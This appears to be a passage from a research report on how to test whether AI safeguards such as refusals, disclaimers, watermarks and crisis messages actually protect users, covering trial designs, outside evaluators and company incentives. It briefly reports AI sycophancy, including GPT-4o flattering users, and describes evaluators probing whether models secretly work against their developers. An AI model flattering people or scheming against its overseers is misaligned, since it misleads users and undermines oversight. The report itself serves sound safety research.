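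Counting the harm is harder than enrolling people, because a chatbot's logs don't record an overdose. If a company learns of only half the cases, it needs to enroll twice as many users. It could ask participants for permission to check their health records. It could also contact them later, but only 41.3% of people answered the follow-up question in Koko's first trial of crisis referrals.

Measuring an intermediate behaviour, such as calling a helpline, avoids most of these problems, but such behaviour is a surrogate outcome, and an increase in calls is a benefit only if calling makes people safer. Researchers could run a trial of several thousand chatbot users to see which message leads to more calls, and a separate, longer study of what happens to callers. Small companies could also agree on the same messages and outcomes in advance and pool their results.

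### Testing without taking protection away

Switching off crisis messages for half of all suicidal users would be hard to defend, even though nobody has shown that the messages work. But researchers can sometimes make a fair comparison without leaving anyone unprotected.

One option is a staggered rollout, in which a company introduces a new message in two more regions each month, in random order, until all 12 have it. Nobody would lose an existing protection, and researchers could compare each region with its own past and with the regions still waiting.

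Twelve regions is a small sample, however, even if millions of people live in them. A local news story could affect everyone in a region at once, so adding users within each region helps less than adding regions. Giving individual accounts the message in random order avoids this problem. Either way, the comparison ends when everyone has the message, so a staggered rollout can't show whether people ignore it a year later.

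Another option is to compare two versions of a safeguard when nobody knows which is better. Google did this with its warnings about child abuse material, and Koko did it with crisis referrals. A similar comparison is possible for each of the six beliefs:

| Safeguard | Versions to compare | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | A bare refusal, or one that offers a lawful alternative | Whether the user rewords the request |
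| Disclaimer | A notice on every answer, or only on risky ones | Whether users check risky answers |
| AI label | "AI-generated", or a label that also explains what is misleading | Whether people share the post |
| Watermark | An announcement by email, or a demonstration of the detector in class | How many students hand in a chatbot's work |
| Crisis message | A phone number, or a number and a question about what stops the person calling | Whether they get help, and how they are a month later |
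| Human reviewer | Few planted errors, or many | The share of errors caught |

This design has no group without the safeguard, so if two disclaimers perform equally well, both may work or neither may. Making the versions very different helps. New York requires a not-human reminder at least every three hours, so a company could legally show it every hour to a random half of adult users. If hourly reminders changed nothing, rarer ones probably don't do much either. The company should stop the trial early if the reminders seem to upset people, as Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear they might.

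For milder risks, a control group with no safeguard can be acceptable. Ibrahim and colleagues included one in their trial of sycophancy warnings, and afterwards told all participants that the flattery was part of the experiment and not a judgement of their behaviour.

Refusals are harder to test because a control group would get help with dangerous requests. But some filters already create a comparison. For example, a filter might score each request for danger from 0 to 100 and block anything above 80. Requests that score 79 and 81 are nearly the same, but only the first gets an answer. A company could estimate the effect of a refusal, without changing any decision, by comparing what the two groups of users do over the next month, such as how often they make clearly harmful requests. This method, called a regression discontinuity design, estimates the effect only for borderline requests,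 which the most dangerous people may not make.

### Following people who go elsewhere

None of these designs shows a company what its users do on other services. The simplest way to study displacement is in a laboratory. Researchers could pay volunteers to finish a harmless task, such as writing a product review, give them all a chatbot and a web browser, and instruct the chatbot to refuse the task for a random half. The results would show how many of the people who were refused found equivalent help elsewhere and how much time they lost, which are two of the least certain numbers in calculations of what refusals prevent.

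Paid volunteers have a reason to keep trying, so the experiment could exaggerate how many people switch. Varying the payment would show how persistence changes with motivation. If most people gave up when they stood to gain 50 cents but hardly anyone did at $20, refusals would look useful against idle curiosity but weak against fraud.

A panel would capture more natural behaviour. Several thousand people would agree to let researchers record which AI tools they use, across all companies. This could work well for common behaviour, such as students changing chatbots to avoid a watermark. It works badly for rare misuse, because people who plan a crime are unlikely to join and the panel would record few cases. If one member in 1,000 received a refusal for a harmful request each month, a panel of 10,000 would yield about 120 cases a year, enough to estimate the share who switched tools only to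 within nine percentage points.

Companies could instead share totals, without identifying any users. One company would tighten a filter on a randomly chosen date, and its competitors would report how many similar requests they received before and after. If the first company turned away 1,000 more requests a day and the others together gained 600, about 60% of the requests probably moved. Repeating this on several random dates would also separate the filter's effect from the effect of news coverage, which isn't possible for the Grok restrictions or the closure of MrDeepfakes, even with a synthetic control. The totals would still miss requests to open-weight models, because nobody counts what people ask a model on their own computer.

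Researchers could also compare countries. Under OpenAI's plan for its watermark, students in Ireland will get marked text from ChatGPT by default, while students across the border in Northern Ireland will not. Researchers could survey students anonymously on both sides, before and after the change, about which chatbots they use and whether they hand in the results as their own. This would test both whether the watermark deters students from handing in chatbot text and whether it moves them to other chatbots.

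### What outsiders can check

Many of these tests require data that only companies have. Nemecek and colleagues sort disputed claims about watermarks into three classes, according to what it would take to settle them. The same classes fit other safeguards:

| Class of claim | Example about watermarks | Similar question about people |
|---|---|---|
| Publicly testable | Does the watermark add hidden characters to the text? | Do volunteers check an answer more often when it carries a disclaimer? |
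| Testable with the company's help | Does the watermark make Claude's own answers worse? | What do users do after a particular chatbot refuses them? |
| Untestable without new institutions | Does the company give each customer a different key? | Do people refused by one company get the same help from another? |

A claim's class can depend on how general the claim is. For example, the tests by Nemecek and colleagues cover the published watermarking method but not the version inside Claude. Research on people has the same limit, because a banner in a researcher's chat window may affect people differently from the small grey line they have seen under ChatGPT every day for two years.

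Progress would be easiest on the middle class of beliefs. To compare answers with and without a watermark, a company only has to change a setting and publish both sets. Nemecek and colleagues argue that such evidence is easy to produce, so its absence is the companies' choice. Google's comparison in Gemini supports their claim that the test is feasible, although outsiders could not check the results because Google published only totals. Providing data on users would take more work because a company would have to protect their privacy, but many companies already run experiments on new features.

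For the last class, Nemecek and colleagues call for accredited auditors and an agreed evaluation method. Without an agreed method, the same watermark could pass one benchmark and fail another. A regulator testing whether crisis messages work would have the same problem if one company counted clicks on a helpline link and another counted completed calls.

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that companies should test each model both before and after adding safeguards, and publish both results. The first test shows how dangerous the model would be if someone bypassed the safeguards or stole the model, and the second shows whether the safeguards hold.

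They demonstrated the idea on four models that are now obsolete. Because they had no access to versions without safeguards, they measured the models' knowledge with chemistry questions harmless enough not to trigger refusals. They then turned the questions into requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70% to 75% of the questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with 50% of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. A knowledge test alone would have made the two look equally risky, and a refusal test alone would not have distinguished o1 from Gemini 1.5 Pro, even though a failure of Gemini's safeguards would have mattered less because it had much less chemistry knowledge.

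Reporting both results would distinguish a model that is safe because it knows little from one that is safe because it refuses. Both results describe only the model's output. Uplift tests can extend the comparison to what people can do with that output, as in the two Amazon ran, one before and one after it strengthened its model's safeguards.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Some outsiders have recently gained access to information that AI companies used to keep to themselves. They include embedded evaluators, who are independent experts working inside a company. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consultancy Accenture, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). A month later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent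 evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. The team has six members, according to EconoTimes's *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would assess its models.

| Evaluator | Company | What it will examine |
|---|---|---|
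| METR | Anthropic | The risks of building Anthropic's models |
| Accenture | Anthropic | Models' behaviour and alignment, and their safeguards |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in a large training run, and the systems that monitor models |
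| Transluce | OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception |

None of the published descriptions includes measuring how safeguards affect users. OpenAI says its first assessments concern "alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Transluce will look at manipulation as a behaviour that OpenAI's tests should detect, rather than at its effects on people. Accenture's work could most easily include such effects, since testing a safeguard could involve testing it on people, but Anthropic's announcement does not mention doing so.

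These priorities are understandable while companies worry about losing control of their own models. But evaluators with this kind of access could also answer some questions about users with little extra work. With suitable privacy protection, they could count how many refused users reword their request, or check whether a company had tested its warnings and never published the results.

Access alone would not settle such questions, because companies also control part of what evaluators may publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In it, METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's operations in the UK and Ireland, defended the redactions in a letter to a parliamentary committee. White wrote that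 the information could help other developers move faster, but accepted that its absence "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

OpenAI's evaluators have narrower access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that OpenAI will decide on any requests for more access. Transluce may not publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally, but it will disclose which requests OpenAI declined. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), researchers said the programme falls far short of the access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

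Companies would have fewer good reasons to keep the results of trials on users secret. Learning that a crisis message raised helpline calls by two percentage points would not help a competitor train a stronger model. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before outside assessors publish them. Such a delay makes sense for a security hole, which criminals could exploit, but much less sense for a disclaimer that nobody reads.

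### Why a company might prefer not to know

A company can comply with a law requiring warnings without finding out whether the warnings work. New York can penalise a company that leaves out its reminders, but a company that includes them complies even if they have no effect. The EU's labelling rules likewise require only that people receive the information, whether or not it changes their minds. California's planned count of crisis referrals has a similar weakness, since a company can raise the count without helping anyone.

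A company gains little by testing a legally required safeguard such as a disclaimer. If the safeguard works, the company keeps doing what the law already required. If it doesn't, journalists and lawyers suing the company can use the result as evidence, and the company may have to replace a line of text with an expensive change to its product. A disclaimer may also be there partly to limit liability, which doesn't depend on whether users become more careful.

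There is only indirect evidence that these incentives explain the lack of tests. OpenAI's long delay in releasing a watermark shows that commercial worries can hold back a safeguard, and Nemecek and colleagues show that companies withhold evidence they could easily supply. The Singapore Consensus argues that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods are not enough without stronger incentives to use them. But there appears to be no documented case of an AI company hiding a failed trial of a warning or label, and some companies may never have thought to run a trial.

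Companies also publish unwelcome results. Anthropic reported how few dangerous commands its testers stopped, and Amazon reported that its unreleased model gave people material help in planning radiological attacks. Both companies had a remedy to announce at the same time, which makes bad news easier to publish. OpenAI acknowledged that its tests had missed GPT-4o's excessive sycophancy in 2025, but the problem had already reached users. A better counterexample is Pornhub, which worked with outside researchers who reported how rarely its chatbot led anyone to a helpline's website.

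Registering trials in advance would make it harder to hide disappointing results. Before collecting data, researchers would publish their plan, including what would count as failure, as Ibrahim and colleagues did. The record would also show when a company had started a trial and never reported it.

Lawmakers could change the incentives more directly. They could let a company vary or delay a required warning for some users if an ethics board approves the trial and the company publishes the results. They could also ask companies to report outcomes, such as how many people contacted a helpline after a referral. Companies would then need to know whether their measures work, although they might report whichever outcome looked best unless the law specified one.

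### Findings that outlast a model

Even a well-run trial may be out of date by the time it appears. Ibrahim and colleagues published their results in 2026, but their chatbot ran on a version of GPT-4o from November 2024. A company can always respond to such results by saying that its new model is different.

The reply is fair for some findings. How much help a model gives a novice, how often it refuses, and whether a human reviewer knows more than it does all depend on the model. Researchers should expect to measure these again with each major release.

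Findings about people probably last longer, especially when they match what researchers saw before chatbots existed. A 2010 study by Chan and Sengupta, cited by Ibrahim and colleagues, suggests that flattery from another person still works on people who recognise it as insincere. Ibrahim and colleagues got a similar result with a chatbot. They also cite an experiment by Marvel and Ju (2026) in which warnings did not stop a sycophantic AI from making people overconfident in political discussions. Dench and Joyce's students ignored a warning that was about plagiarism software, not AI. The worries that kept Koko's users from calling a helpline are also unlikely to disappear when a new model is released.

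Other findings depend on both human behavior and the current state of AI. People will probably keep paying less attention to a system that is nearly always right, but the size of the drop depends on the system's error rate. AI labels may lose their effect as AI content becomes common. The share of users who find equivalent help elsewhere after a refusal will probably rise as open-weight models improve, even if users try no harder to find it.

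Researchers can deal with this by measuring the two parts separately. In the simple formula for refusals, a company could measure a model's refusal rate within days of release. Measuring the share of users who find help elsewhere takes longer and requires human participants, but a standing panel could update that figure once a year.

A company could also keep a trial running through several releases, randomly assigning each new user to one of two versions of a warning. Each model change would apply to both groups, so the comparison would remain fair. If a new model flattered people less, a warning about flattery would have less to prevent, so the gap between the groups should shrink. The company could measure that change without designing a new study.
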